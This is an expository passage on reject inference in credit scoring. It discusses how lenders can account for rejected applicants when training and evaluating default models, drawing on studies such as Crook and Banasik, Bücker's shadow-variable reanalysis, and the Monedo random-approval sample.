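A model fitted to accepted applicants is estimating exactly the quantity that the lender wants for everyone. Write p(X) for this risk. Statisticians usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the p that makes the recorded data most probable. Each applicant contributes one factor to that probability:

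- p(X) for an accepted applicant who defaulted
- 1 − p(X) for an accepted applicant who repaid
- p(X) + [1 − p(X)] = 1 for a rejected applicant, who might have done either.

The last factor is 1 whatever p is, so rejected applicants provide no evidence for one version of the model over another. (The chances of acceptance also enter the calculation, but only as separate factors that don't involve p.) Hand and Henley likewise wrote in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) that the distribution of rejected applicants can't help without additional assumptions. Chen and Åstebro (2003), in *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference*, also argue that a lender doesn't need reject inference if labels are missing at random. Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, makes the same point about extrapolation and adds that a model built on approved applicants already extrapolates quite well.

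The argument also requires a correctly specified model, meaning one that can match the true p(X) with some choice of weights. Suppose that default rates are 4%, 6% and 8% for accepted applicants whose debts are 10%, 20% and 30% of their income. A straight line fits these rates perfectly and predicts 14% for a rejected applicant with debts of 60%. This prediction needs no correction if the true risk follows the line. But if the true risk bends upwards to 30%, the prediction is far too low, and extrapolated labels would only repeat it. Reweighting could help a little by giving more weight to the most indebted borrowers, provided that the bend has already begun among them.

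In *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring*, Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2019) examine when leaving out rejected applicants biases logistic regression. If the model is correct and labels are missing at random, leaving them out makes the estimates less precise but not biased. If either condition fails, the estimates are generally biased, no matter how much data there is. They consider it most plausible that labels in lending are missing not at random.

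Henley's sample from a mail-order company, which included the true creditworthiness of rejected applicants, shows how large the difference can be. Among everyone in the sample with a court judgment for debt in the previous 26 weeks, 23% were good payers. Among those the company's earlier scorecard had accepted, 45% were. The scorecard accepted people with a recent judgment only if the rest of their application was strong. A new model trained only on accepted applicants, using the judgment but not those other strengths, would therefore estimate that people with a recent judgment were nearly twice as likely to be good payers as they really were.

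Rejected applications can help predict default if the analyst assumes how applicants' features are distributed. Suppose the incomes of good payers follow one bell curve and those of defaulters another. The incomes of all applicants, including rejects, then help the analyst estimate where each curve lies and how many people belong to it. Ehrhardt and colleagues tried a model of this type on loans from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, a large French lender. It ranked borrowers worse than the model that ignored rejects, at every rejection rate they simulated, because the assumed distributions didn't fit the data.

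Measured accuracy may need correction even when the model itself does not, because accepted applicants are a different mix of easy and hard cases than applicants as a whole, as in the simulation by Corbin and colleagues.

### A lender that accepted almost everyone

Lenders can rarely check these methods, because they would need the repayment records of people they rejected. Crook and Banasik had such records from a British credit provider that occasionally accepted almost everyone who applied, at some cost, to learn about its whole applicant population. The data covered 12,208 people who applied in 1997 and included the decision the provider would normally have made about each. An account counted as "bad" if it went to debt recovery within 12 months.

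Under its normal rule, the provider would have accepted about two-thirds of the applicants. The researchers trained one model on that group and another on all applicants, then tested both on a separate sample of all applicants. The first had an AUC of 0.782 and the second 0.784, so a perfect method of reject inference could have raised the AUC very little. One likely reason is that nearly 30% of the applicants the provider would have accepted turned out bad, so the first model's training data included many bad accounts.

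Crook and Banasik had to simulate stricter lending in order to study it. They built an acceptance model from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to score the 9,668 from England and Wales. They sorted these by score into five bands of equal size, with repayment rates ranging from 89% in the top band to 45% in the bottom. They then treated the lender as if it had accepted only the top band, or only the top two, and so on. The acceptance and repayment models each used some features that the other lacked, to imitate how scorecards change over time.

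The table shows the share of test cases that each model classified correctly.

| Share of applicants accepted | No correction, tested on accepted applicants | No correction, tested on everyone | Extrapolation, tested on everyone | Reweighting, tested on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
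| 80% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 72.6% | 72.8% |

A model trained on everyone was right about 73.7% of applicants. The strictest lender's model was about 3.5 percentage points less accurate because it was trained without the other four-fifths, and neither correction recovered any of that loss. The error in measuring accuracy was much larger. A lender that tested this model only on the top fifth would report 89.3%, which is 19 points higher than its accuracy on all applicants. Even that figure is barely better than the roughly 89% the lender would get by predicting that every accepted applicant repays.

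Most of the 3.5 points came from a badly placed cutoff. The researchers set each cutoff so that the model predicted the right number of bad accounts among the applicants it had learned from. Only 11% of applicants in the top fifth were bad, compared with 33% of all applicants. When the researchers moved the cutoff to match the rate for all applicants, without changing the model, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.6%. So the strict lender would have gained more from learning the default rate across all applicants than from adjusting the weights in its scorecard.

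Banasik and Crook later tested the bivariate probit model on the same bands. For the strictest lender, its AUC was 0.7844, compared with 0.7842 for an ordinary probit model. The estimated correlation between the hidden factors ranged from −0.10 to −0.01 across the bands, and no estimate was distinguishable from zero. Combining the probit model with reweighting made predictions worse in most cases.

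Reweighting failed in this study because it gave enormous weights to a few unrepresentative people, which made the estimates noisier without showing what bad risks look like. With only the top fifth accepted, 37 accepted applicants in the training data, each with less than about a 10% chance of acceptance, had to represent 4,641 people. Of those 37, 31 (84%) repaid, compared with only 61% of applicants outside the top fifth.

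These results come from one lender, and a formula generated the simulated rejections. No loan officer interviewed anyone, so there was little of the hidden information that selection models are designed to correct for. Banasik and Crook say the methods would succeed only if the acceptance decision contained a lot of information about repayment that the new model lacks. Their experiment doesn't show how the methods perform in that situation.

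Other tests also found small gains or none. Henley compared scorecards by the share of bad payers among the 70% of applicants they ranked highest. That share was 19.7% for a model trained on everyone, 20.2% for one trained on the 70% whom an earlier scorecard had accepted, and 21.1% when the earlier scorecard had accepted only half. When he weakened the earlier scorecard by giving it fewer features, the difference disappeared. A lender with a good scorecard has more to correct, because the applicants it accepts differ more from those it rejects.

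The Crédit Agricole tests used loans that the company had already made and hid the outcomes of those below a rising cutoff. *Reject Inference* reports results for three sets of between 28,000 and 180,000 loans. All the methods performed much alike, and all deteriorated once the simulated acceptance rate fell below half, when few defaults remained to learn from. *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021), a fuller version of the research, concludes that no method is uniformly better than the others.

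Nguyen studied 198,587 applications to a French bank that rejected more than 70% of them. She found that reweighting and parcelling gave more accurate results than fuzzy augmentation or Heckman's correction, and that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affected the scorecard's forecasts. But the bank had no repayment information for the 142,571 people it rejected, so she could show that the corrections change the scorecard, but not that they improve its predictions for those people.

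### What a shadow variable does

Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer (2013) also favoured correction in *Reject inference in consumer credit scoring with nonignorable missing data*. Using data from a German bank, they found that their method gave significantly different estimates from a model that ignored refused customers, and concluded that banks shouldn't ignore them. The method allows acceptance to depend on whether the applicant would have repaid, and it needs a shadow variable to estimate that dependence.

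A shadow variable is a recorded characteristic that helps to predict default but makes no difference to whether the bank accepts an applicant, among people with the same outcome and the same other features. It is roughly the reverse of an instrument, such as being assigned a lenient judge, which changes the decision but not the outcome.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants who have lived at their address for years and 1,000 who moved recently. The recent movers default more often, but the bank ignores whether applicants have moved.

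| | Accepted and repaid | Accepted and defaulted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long at the same address | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| Moved recently | 450 | 200 | 350 |

Write g for the bank's chance of accepting someone who would repay, and b for its chance of accepting someone who would default. Since moving plays no further part, g and b are the same in both rows. Dividing the accepted people of each kind by their chance of acceptance gives the total number of that kind, so

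600/g + 100/b = 1,000

450/g + 200/b = 1,000.

The solution is g = 75% and b = 50%. The 300 observed defaults therefore imply that 600 of the 2,000 applicants, or 30%, would default if accepted, compared with 22% of those actually accepted. The bank has measured its officers' hidden knowledge without observing any rejected applicant's outcome.

Now suppose that movers default no more often than anyone else, and that the bank sees 525 repayments and 150 defaults in each group. The two equations are then identical, and many pairs of g and b satisfy them. The overall default rate could be anything from 15% to 47.5%, the same range as without any assumptions. If movers default only slightly more often, the equations have a single solution, but small sampling errors will change it a lot.

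The other condition matters just as much. Suppose the true default rates are again 20% for settled applicants and 40% for movers, and the officers have no hidden knowledge, but the bank counts moving against people, accepting 70% of movers and 75% of the rest. The same calculation would give g = 81% and b = 58%, as if the officers could spot defaulters, and an overall default rate of 37%. The true overall rate is 30%, and the rate among accepted applicants is also about 30%, so the correction would make the estimate much less accurate.

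### The German bank

The German data cover 9,780 applications for consumer credit. The bank used a scorecard with 13 characteristics to accept 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The 2013 study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance among the 13.

In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed his own earlier study. He reproduced its estimates almost exactly, then checked the condition that the original study had not examined, whether months at the address predicted default. He found that they didn't, with a score of 0.33 on a test statistic for which he requires at least 10. A characteristic unrelated to default would typically score about 0.45.

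The published estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's reanalysis gives a nominal 95% range from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times. He describes the low end as barely selective and the high end as effectively deterministic, and cautions that the 95% level isn't guaranteed when the shadow variable is so weak.

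Choosing a different characteristic would not have solved the problem. The data were consistent with four of the 13 characteristics having no further role in acceptance, but none of those four scored above 3.0 as a predictor of default. Only the credit bureau score passed the threshold, at 16.8, and it was also among the three characteristics that most influenced acceptance.

The result was the same in a far larger dataset from Lending Club, an American online lender. It published 1,839,397 applications from 2014, of which it had funded 223,102. All six characteristics that Bücker examined affected acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but it explained acceptance about five times as well as it explained repayment. Lending Club funded nobody with a score below 662, and about two-thirds of the applicants it declined scored below that.

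The German bank's data also had an overlap problem. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so some accepted newcomers had to represent hundreds of people. After ordinary reweighting, the 4,000 accepted applicants carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

### Why a good scorecard leaves no shadow variable

Bücker argues that these failures follow from how lenders score applicants. If a bank uses the score that best predicts repayment, and recent movers default more often than applicants whose other characteristics are the same, the bank will take points off for moving. If it also accepts people with higher scores more readily, then of two applicants who are otherwise alike and would both repay, the mover is less likely to get the loan. Moving therefore affects acceptance and can't be a shadow variable.

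Moving would qualify as a shadow variable only if it helped predict the outcome and the bank's score ignored it. But a bank looking for the best score ignores a characteristic only if it adds nothing to the prediction, so the bank will already have used any characteristic predictive enough to serve as a shadow variable.

Bücker's proof assumes that whatever else affects acceptance is unrelated to repayment. Labels are then missing at random once the analyst has all the applicant characteristics the bank uses, so the analyst doesn't need a shadow variable. Analysts want one when loan officers also have information that analysts can't see. The proof doesn't cover that case, but the reasoning should usually still apply, since points lost for moving would still reduce an applicant's chances of acceptance.

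It doesn't help much if the scorecard captures only part of a characteristic's effect. In Bücker's simulations, a characteristic's power to predict default stayed at about 1.3 times its influence on acceptance as long as the score used any substantial part of it. The ratio rose sharply only when the useful part took a form the score couldn't represent.

Suppose that the youngest and oldest applicants default more than those in the middle, but the scorecard can only add or subtract points steadily with age. The fitted slope may be zero, in which case age gets no points. Distance from middle age would then predict default without affecting acceptance. A shadow variable might also exist if the analyst studies a different outcome from the one the bank predicts, such as default over five years instead of one, or if the bank fitted its score to a different population. Officers who override the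 score don't create a shadow variable, because their overrides give characteristics another way to affect acceptance. If the bank adopts a more flexible model, that model will capture the pattern in age. When Bücker let the simulated score represent the full relationship, the ratio fell to 1.

Without a shadow variable, the analyst can still assume a limit on the officers' hidden knowledge. Bücker did this for the bank's 5,908 existing customers, looking at the nine scorecard weights that were statistically significant in a model of accepted applicants. When he estimated the weights for all applicants, three of the nine could no longer be distinguished from zero, even assuming no hidden knowledge, because the data contain less information about rejected applicants. He then allowed good risks to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad risks with the same characteristics. After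 accounting for sampling error, he could be confident of the sign of only one weight, the one for the lowest class of credit bureau score.

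## A lender that approved some applicants at random

Bücker could only put limits on what the German bank's rejected applicants would have done. Monedo, an online lender that made small consumer loans in Spain, lent to 1,967 people without scoring them first, including people its scorecard would normally have refused, and recorded who repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, published in a journal in 2025, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used this sample to check methods of reject inference against real outcomes.

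| | Accepted after scoring | Rejected after scoring | Approved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 39,579 | 18,047 | 1,967 |
| Share of bad loans | 39% | Unknown | 66% |

The applications date from 2013 to 2019. Monedo recorded 2,409 features for each, including stated income, bank transactions and the time the applicant took to fill in the online form. A loan counts as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

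The random sample comes close to ground truth because Monedo approved these applicants by chance. Every kind of applicant could be in it, so a model's accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on everyone who was applying. The sampling error is small; the bad rate of 66% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

Even so, the sample leaves out people who never applied, perhaps because they expected a refusal. It shows whether people repaid the loan that Monedo offered, not whether they would have repaid a larger or cheaper one. It also describes one lender's applicants in particular years, and a recession or a new advertising campaign could make it outdated.

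The table shows that Monedo accepted 69% of the scored applications, but Kozodoi and colleagues give its historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. The 69% can't be right for the population the random sample was drawn from. For the overall bad rate to reach 66%, about 22,600 rejected applicants would have had to default, and the data contain only 18,047. With an acceptance rate of 20% to 40%, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have had to default, which is believable. The data may therefore include only some of the rejected applications. Alternatively, the random sample may come from a riskier period or mix of applicants, in which case it is a poorer guide to the 57,626 scored applications.

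### Bias-aware self-learning

Self-learning is a form of repeated extrapolation in which each round labels only the rejected applicants that the current model is most confident about. If the first labels are wrong, later rounds build on the mistakes. Kozodoi and colleagues designed bias-aware self-learning to limit this damage, mainly by labelling very few people. With the settings they chose for Monedo, it has five steps:

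1. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns what accepted applicants look like and scores each rejected applicant for similarity. The lender drops the least similar 1%, because predictions about them would be the least reliable.
2. The lender picks a random 30% of the remaining rejects and estimates their risk with a logistic regression trained on accepted applicants.
3. It labels the 1% with the lowest estimated risk as good and the 2% with the highest as bad. It adds more bad cases than good ones because rejected applicants probably default more often.
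4. It adds these cases to the training data and trains the scorecard itself, a more powerful model built from many decision trees.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to five times, and stops early if the scorecard's estimated performance no longer improves.

The first round labels only about 160 of the 18,047 rejects. In simulations where the researchers knew every outcome, the best scorecards used labels for roughly 3% to 9% of rejects. Labelling every reject made the training data look almost exactly like the applicant population, but the harm from errors in the labels usually outweighed this benefit.

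Extrapolated labels add no information about repayment. They probably help because logistic regression produces the labels and decision trees then learn from them. If risk rises with debt among accepted applicants, logistic regression continues that trend at higher debts, while a tree model gives everyone beyond the highest debt it has seen the same risk. Training on the labels passes the continued trend on to the trees. The labels therefore add the assumption that trends among accepted applicants continue among rejected ones.

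Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to compare the method with eight other corrections and with ignoring rejects. The last column shows the bad rate if the lender approved the safest applicants, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Label all rejects as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Autoencoder (a network that re-encodes the features) | 0.730 | 30.6% |
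| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Ignore rejects | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Extrapolation with a cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's model in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Six of the nine corrections left the lender with more bad loans than making no correction, although parcelling was worse by only a tenth of a point. An AUC measured on 1,967 people has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, but the order of the four methods that scored between 0.803 and 0.804 still means little.

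For parcelling, the researchers tried factors of 1, 2 and 3 and settled on 1, which assumes that rejects are no riskier than accepted applicants with the same score. This makes sense for a lender that automated its decisions, because no loan officer was using information from outside the file. In the researchers' simulations, Heckman's model did better than bias-aware self-learning once staff overrode more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions based on information the scorecard lacked, but it did very badly when there were few overrides. A lender that doesn't know how much hidden information its staff use would take a considerable risk by adopting Heckman's model.

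The gain from bias-aware self-learning is real but modest, and its size is uncertain. Kozodoi and colleagues tested an earlier version on the same applications in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, when the lender was called Kreditech. That version raised the AUC from 0.801 to 0.807, about a third of the later gain. Both versions were tested on the same 1,967 people, so a test on another lender's random sample would be more convincing. The later simulations also suggest that the method helps mainly when a lender accepts fewer than 20% of applicants. Those simulations assumed that 70% of applicants would default, close to Monedo's 66%, so the confusion over Monedo's acceptance rate matters.

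### Drawing labels for the test set

A lender also needs to know how good its scorecard is. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a method called Bayesian evaluation. The lender builds a test set from both accepted and rejected applicants, and gives each rejected applicant a prior probability of default, usually taken from an old credit score. It uses these priors to label the rejected applicants at random, so someone with a prior of 30% counts as a default in about 30% of the draws. It calculates the AUC, or any other measure, on the completed test set, then draws new labels and repeats the calculation until the average settles.

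Suppose a new scorecard would approve 60 people. The lender had previously accepted 40 of them, of whom 4 defaulted, and rejected the other 20, who each have a 30% prior probability of default. Tested only on the accepted applicants, the scorecard has a default rate of 10%. Drawing outcomes for the other 20 from the prior adds 6 defaults on average, which raises the estimate to 10 out of 60, or 16.7%.

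This version of accuracy on filled-in labels uses random draws instead of fixed guesses. The lender never updates the prior, despite the name, because it never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

The procedure worked well on the Monedo data. The researchers compared each method's estimates with the scorecard's performance on the random sample. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error).

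| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 3.6 points |
| Reweight the accepted applicants | 0.128 | 0.035 | 3.2 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 1.3 points |

Testing on accepted applicants can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on the measure. In the 2019 experiments, an ordinary scorecard had an AUC of 0.730 on accepted applicants and 0.801 on the random sample. As in Cook's simulation, people who have already passed a similar screening are harder to tell apart. The scorecard's Brier score, however, looked better on accepted applicants (0.183) than on the random sample (0.209).

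Kozodoi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a lender receives 100 applications at a time, approves the 15 that look safest and retrains its scorecard on the results. The bad rate among approved loans seemed to be 1.4% when measured on accepted applicants, but it was about 21% when measured on a representative sample.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different slices of the population. The measure covers the safest 20% to 40% of the test set. When the test set contains only previously accepted applicants, that is the safest 3% to 6% of everyone who applied. In the representative sample, it is the safest 20% to 40% of everyone. Only 30% of the simulated applicants would repay, so a lender that approved 40% of them would have at least one bad loan in four, even with a perfect model. The 1.4% figure is correct for the safest 3% to 6% of applicants, but a lender planning to approve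 more people shouldn't rely on it.

Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error in this simulation from 20 percentage points to 9, but a 9-point error could still ruin a lender.

### Whether evaluation matters more than training

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that correcting the evaluation is much more promising than correcting the training. According to the published abstract of *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Bayesian evaluation could raise the expected return by up to 5.76 percentage points per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.07 for bias-aware self-learning.

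The evaluation gain comes from choosing how many people to approve. The researchers assumed an average interest rate of 17.33%. If a lender also loses half of what a defaulter owes, its expected profit on a dollar lent to someone with default risk p is

0.173 − 0.587p,

so it pays to approve people whose risk is below about 30%. A lender that tests only on accepted applicants may misjudge how many people meet this condition, and set its acceptance rate too high or too low.

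The researchers calculated the two gains for different kinds of lender. The training gain is for a lender that keeps approving 20% to 40% of applicants, and the evaluation gain is for one that can choose any rate from 10% to 50%. A lender whose acceptance rate is fixed by its budget would get the training gain but little of the evaluation gain. Even a lender that can choose its rate gains little from better evaluation if it loses less than 30% of a defaulter's debt, because every evaluation method then recommends approving as many people as possible. It also gains little if it loses nearly all of the debt, because every method then recommends approving as few as possible.

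The dollar amounts are also questionable. The loan sizes and interest rates come from American payday loan figures, not from Monedo. The preprint reports a gain from Bayesian evaluation of $29.27 on an average loan of $375. That is 7.8 cents per dollar, more than the preprint's own maximum of 5.67 cents.

The general conclusion still looks right, because Crook and Banasik's results for strict lenders also support it. In both studies, the missing outcomes distorted the lender's estimate of its model's performance more than they harmed the model itself. The methods also work together, since bias-aware self-learning uses Bayesian evaluation to decide when to stop labelling. This last step reduced the bad rate among approved loans from 22.5% to 22.1%.

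The benefit also depends on how many features the scorecard uses. The largest gains came with more than 2,000 features, where Bayesian evaluation cut the error in the estimated bad rate from 6.9 points to 0.2. With seven basic features, both methods did only modestly better than ignoring rejects, so a traditional bank with a short scorecard can expect a smaller benefit.

### When old scores mislead

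The accuracy of Bayesian evaluation is limited by the quality of its prior. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this by corrupting the prior in their simulations, either flipping labels at random or shifting all the probabilities up or down. Even with severe corruption, the estimates were better than those based on accepted applicants alone.

Random errors are fairly harmless because they don't favour one model over another. An old score is more likely to be wrong about particular kinds of people. Suppose a lender rejected 50 self-employed and 50 salaried applicants, and 30% of each group would have defaulted. Its old score puts the risk at 60% for the self-employed and 30% for the salaried. One new scorecard would approve the salaried applicants, and a second would approve the self-employed. Using the old score, the lender would estimate a bad rate of 30% for the first scorecard and 60% for the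 second. It would choose the first, which repeats the old score's mistake, although the two are equally good.

The problem is worst when the prior comes from the scorecard under test or a closely related model. If a model is overconfident about people unlike those in its training data, labels drawn from its own predictions will seem to support those predictions. In the simulation with the 9-point error, the prior came from the scorecard under test, after some recalibration.

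An old score will also be too optimistic if loan officers turned people down for good reasons that they didn't record. When Kozodoi and colleagues simulated such decisions, the estimates from Bayesian evaluation became less accurate, though they remained the best available. A change in the economy since the lender built the score would cause a similar problem.

A lender can't check the prior against its own files, but it can show how much its estimate depends on the prior. In the example with 60 approvals, the estimated bad rate was 16.7%. If rejected applicants might be up to 1.5 times as risky as their old scores suggest, the 20 in the example could have up to 9 defaults instead of 6, raising the bad rate to as much as 21.7%. Reporting that range, as Rambachan and colleagues do with their multiplier, is more honest than reporting the average of thousands of draws from a single prior.

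The close agreement on the Monedo data also calls for some caution. Kozodoi and colleagues advise using a test set with accepted and rejected applicants in the same proportions as the population. With the proportions in Monedo's data, the test set's bad rate couldn't exceed 58%, even if every rejected applicant defaulted, but the random sample's bad rate is 66%. Unless the researchers used other proportions, some errors must have cancelled out.

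### The kickout measure

The 2019 paper tried to avoid guessing labels for the test set altogether. Its kickout measure looks at which accepted applicants a scorecard drops after reject inference. The lender first trains an ordinary scorecard and notes which people in a test set of accepted applicants it would approve. It then trains a second scorecard with inferred labels, adds rejected applicants to the test set and applies the same acceptance rate. Some of the people approved before will lose their places, and the lender knows whether they repaid. The published formula simplifies to

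kickout = share of bad cases dropped − share of good cases dropped.

Suppose the ordinary scorecard approved 20 bad and 80 good cases, and the new one drops 10 of the bad (50%) and 16 of the good (20%). Kickout is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value is supposed to mean that reject inference helped.

The measure leaves out the applicants who fill the vacant places. Suppose 26 rejected applicants replace the 26 people dropped. If more than 10 of the replacements default, the lender has more bad loans than before, despite the positive score. This is more likely if rejected applicants are riskier on average, as Kozodoi and colleagues assume, although the scorecard would pick the ones that look safest.

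They tested the measure on 28 variants of self-learning. The variants' ranking by kickout had a correlation of 0.41 with their ranking by AUC on the random sample, while their ranking by AUC on accepted applicants had a correlation of almost exactly zero with it. With only 28 variants, the true correlation for kickout could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.7.

The evidence against testing only on accepted applicants is stronger. Labelling all rejects as bad lowered the AUC on the random sample from 0.801 to 0.680 but raised it on accepted applicants from 0.730 to 0.733, so a lender that looked only at accepted applicants would have mistaken the method for a slight improvement.

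In *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) point out that kickout varies greatly with the acceptance rate. They propose averaging it over every acceptance rate from 1% to 100%, and call the result the area under the kickout. They also propose a new form of self-learning that labels rejected applicants as good only if they resemble accepted borrowers who repaid, and as bad only if they resemble those who defaulted.

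They tested it on Lending Club loans from 2009 to 2012, and on loans from another lender, Home Credit, with simulated rejections. On the Lending Club data, the model that ignored rejects had the highest AUC in most years. The new method usually had an AUC close to that, and it had the highest area under the kickout in most years. Most of the older methods scored near or below zero on that measure. A 2026 version for the machine learning conference ICLR, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, calls this a "fundamental trade-off" between accuracy and performance on rejected applicants.

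That description goes too far. The AUC on the Lending Club data was measured on accepted applicants, and in the 2019 study, AUC measured that way had no relation to performance on the random sample. A method can therefore lose AUC in this test without becoming less accurate on the whole population. Ribeiro and Raimundo also used kickout to choose which round of their method to keep, so its good kickout results are not surprising. Neither of their datasets has a random sample that could be used to check accuracy on the whole population.

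Lending Club's data are also weak for this purpose because the public files contain 151 columns for accepted applicants and only nine for rejected ones. Ribeiro and Raimundo filled in the missing features by copying from similar accepted applicants, which makes rejected applicants look more like accepted ones than they are. Even the columns that both groups share can record different things. *Hidden Tails* (2026) notes that the loan amount for a rejected applicant is the amount requested, while for an accepted one it may be a smaller amount that the lender decided on. A model could learn to tell the groups apart by how Lending Club recorded their data.

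### Reject inference and fairness

Reject inference could make lending fairer by giving more weight to people whom lenders have often refused, but it could also treat those refusals as evidence against them. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups fall into a risky band, and 60% of the accepted applicants in each group defaulted. The lender accepted 80 applicants from the first group and 40 from the second. The table shows the default rate that a new scorecard would learn for each group.

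| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 60% | 60% |
| Extrapolation with fractional labels | 60% | 60% |
| Extrapolation with a 50% cutoff | 68% | 84% |
| Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 | 66% | 78% |

If the rejected applicants were no riskier than the accepted ones, the gaps in the last two rows come entirely from how often the lender refused each group. In a safe band where 10% default, the cutoff helps the second group instead. It labels all the rejects as good, which lowers the default rate to 4% for the second group and 8% for the first. Parcelling still gives the second group a higher rate, 13% against 11%. Whether its factor is justified depends on whether loan officers had good reasons for the extra refusals or were prejudiced.

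There is little evidence on which effect is more common in practice. According to the abstract of a 2025 conference paper, *Reject Inference: Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring?*, researchers have given the question little consideration, and reject inference may amplify bias if protected groups are overrepresented among rejects. The abstract describes a plan to compare extrapolation, parcelling and other methods on Lending Club data, then on a lender's own data that record a protected characteristic. Ribeiro and Raimundo describe their method as fairer and more inclusive, but leave its effect on marginalized groups to future research.

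The most direct results come from Coston and colleagues' partly simulated data on Australian loans. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of applications but received only 19.7% of funded loans. Combining extrapolation with a search for the least unequal model reduced the gap in predicted risk between regions more than a reweighting method did, with a similar AUC. But the search was designed to reduce that gap, so this doesn't show that extrapolation alone would. The simulation also left out hidden information, so it excluded the cases where reject inference is most likely to do harm.

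Random approval would allow a much better test of how groups are treated, because it shows how members of each group who would normally be rejected repay. Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's sample to compare accuracy and profit, and it may be too small to compare the treatment of groups. A group that makes up a tenth of applicants would have about 197 people in the sample, so the standard error of its bad rate would be more than three percentage points.

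## Credit models retrained on their own decisions

Monedo used its random sample to test models at a single point in time. Most lenders retrain their models regularly. Each model's decisions determine which applicants supply the labels for the next one, so a mistake in one model can also distort later ones.

### Two rounds of retraining

Suppose a lender starts by lending to 1,000 applicants without scoring them, and sees what all of them do.

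| Debt | Applicants | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| Medium | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| High | 200 | 140 (70%) |

The first model predicts default for people with high debt and repayment for everyone else. Its predictions are correct for 800 of the 1,000 people. Its recall, the share of defaulters it identifies, is 50% (140 of 280).

The lender then applies this model to 1,000 similar people. It approves the 800 with low or medium debt, 140 of whom default, and trains a second model on those loans alone. Most people in both groups repaid, so the second model predicts that everyone will repay. It has no data on high-debt borrowers, so if it is a decision tree, it assigns them the same 30% risk as people with medium debt.

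| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own training data | 80% | 82.5% |
| Recall on its own training data | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy on all applicants | 80% | 72% |
| Recall on all applicants | 50% | 0% |

Measured accuracy rises because defaulters make up only 17.5% of the new data, compared with 28% of the old, so predicting that everyone repays is right more often. If the lender uses the second model, it will approve the high-debt applicants too, lose money on 140 of them and learn to refuse them again.

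A lender that keeps its older records avoids this mistake. If it adds the 800 new loans to the original 1,000, retraining gives the same model as before. Measured accuracy still rises to 81.1%, and measured recall falls to 33%. After another round they are 81.5% and 25%. The model still catches half of the defaulters who apply, and its measured recall falls only because the defaulters it turns away no longer enter the data. Higher accuracy with lower recall can mean that the model has got worse, or only that the data have changed.

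### The illusion of improvement

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, tested several methods of reject inference in a retraining cycle, using two machine learning methods and three datasets. One dataset covered credit card customers in Taiwan, and the other two covered loans from Lending Club and the Chinese online lender PPDai. As the models were retrained, accuracy improved but recall fell sharply. They conclude that lenders would think their system was improving while its "rejection quality", the ability to screen out defaulters, was getting worse.

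Their remedy is to deliberately approve a fraction of the rejected applicants and record what happens. A lender aiming only for accuracy should never do this, but doing it improves rejection quality. In the example above, suppose the lender also approves a random 5% of the 200 high-debt applicants in the second round. That adds ten loans, of which about seven default.

| Second model | Without the ten loans | With the ten loans |
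|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own training data | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy on all applicants | 72% | 80% |
| Recall on all applicants | 0% | 50% |

The ten loans are enough for the model to learn that most high-debt borrowers default. They slightly lower the model's measured accuracy because they are harder to predict than the average approved loan. If the lender gives each of them a weight of 20, it correctly estimates accuracy at 80% and recall at 50%.

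In the experiments by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, approving 2% to 5% of the applicants who would otherwise be refused was enough to diagnose how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. The number of loans this takes depends on the lender's size. Ten loans give only a rough estimate of the default rate among refused applicants, while a lender with 100,000 applicants would make 1,000 and could estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

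The cost of the extra loans depends on how much the lender loses on a default. If it loses twice what it earns on a repaid loan, the 800 ordinary loans earn 380 units and the ten extra ones lose 11, or about 3% of the profit. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated environment for testing debt collection policies, choosing 8% of actions at random lowered the expected score by only about 0.5%, but a badly chosen reminder to a debtor usually costs less than a bad loan.

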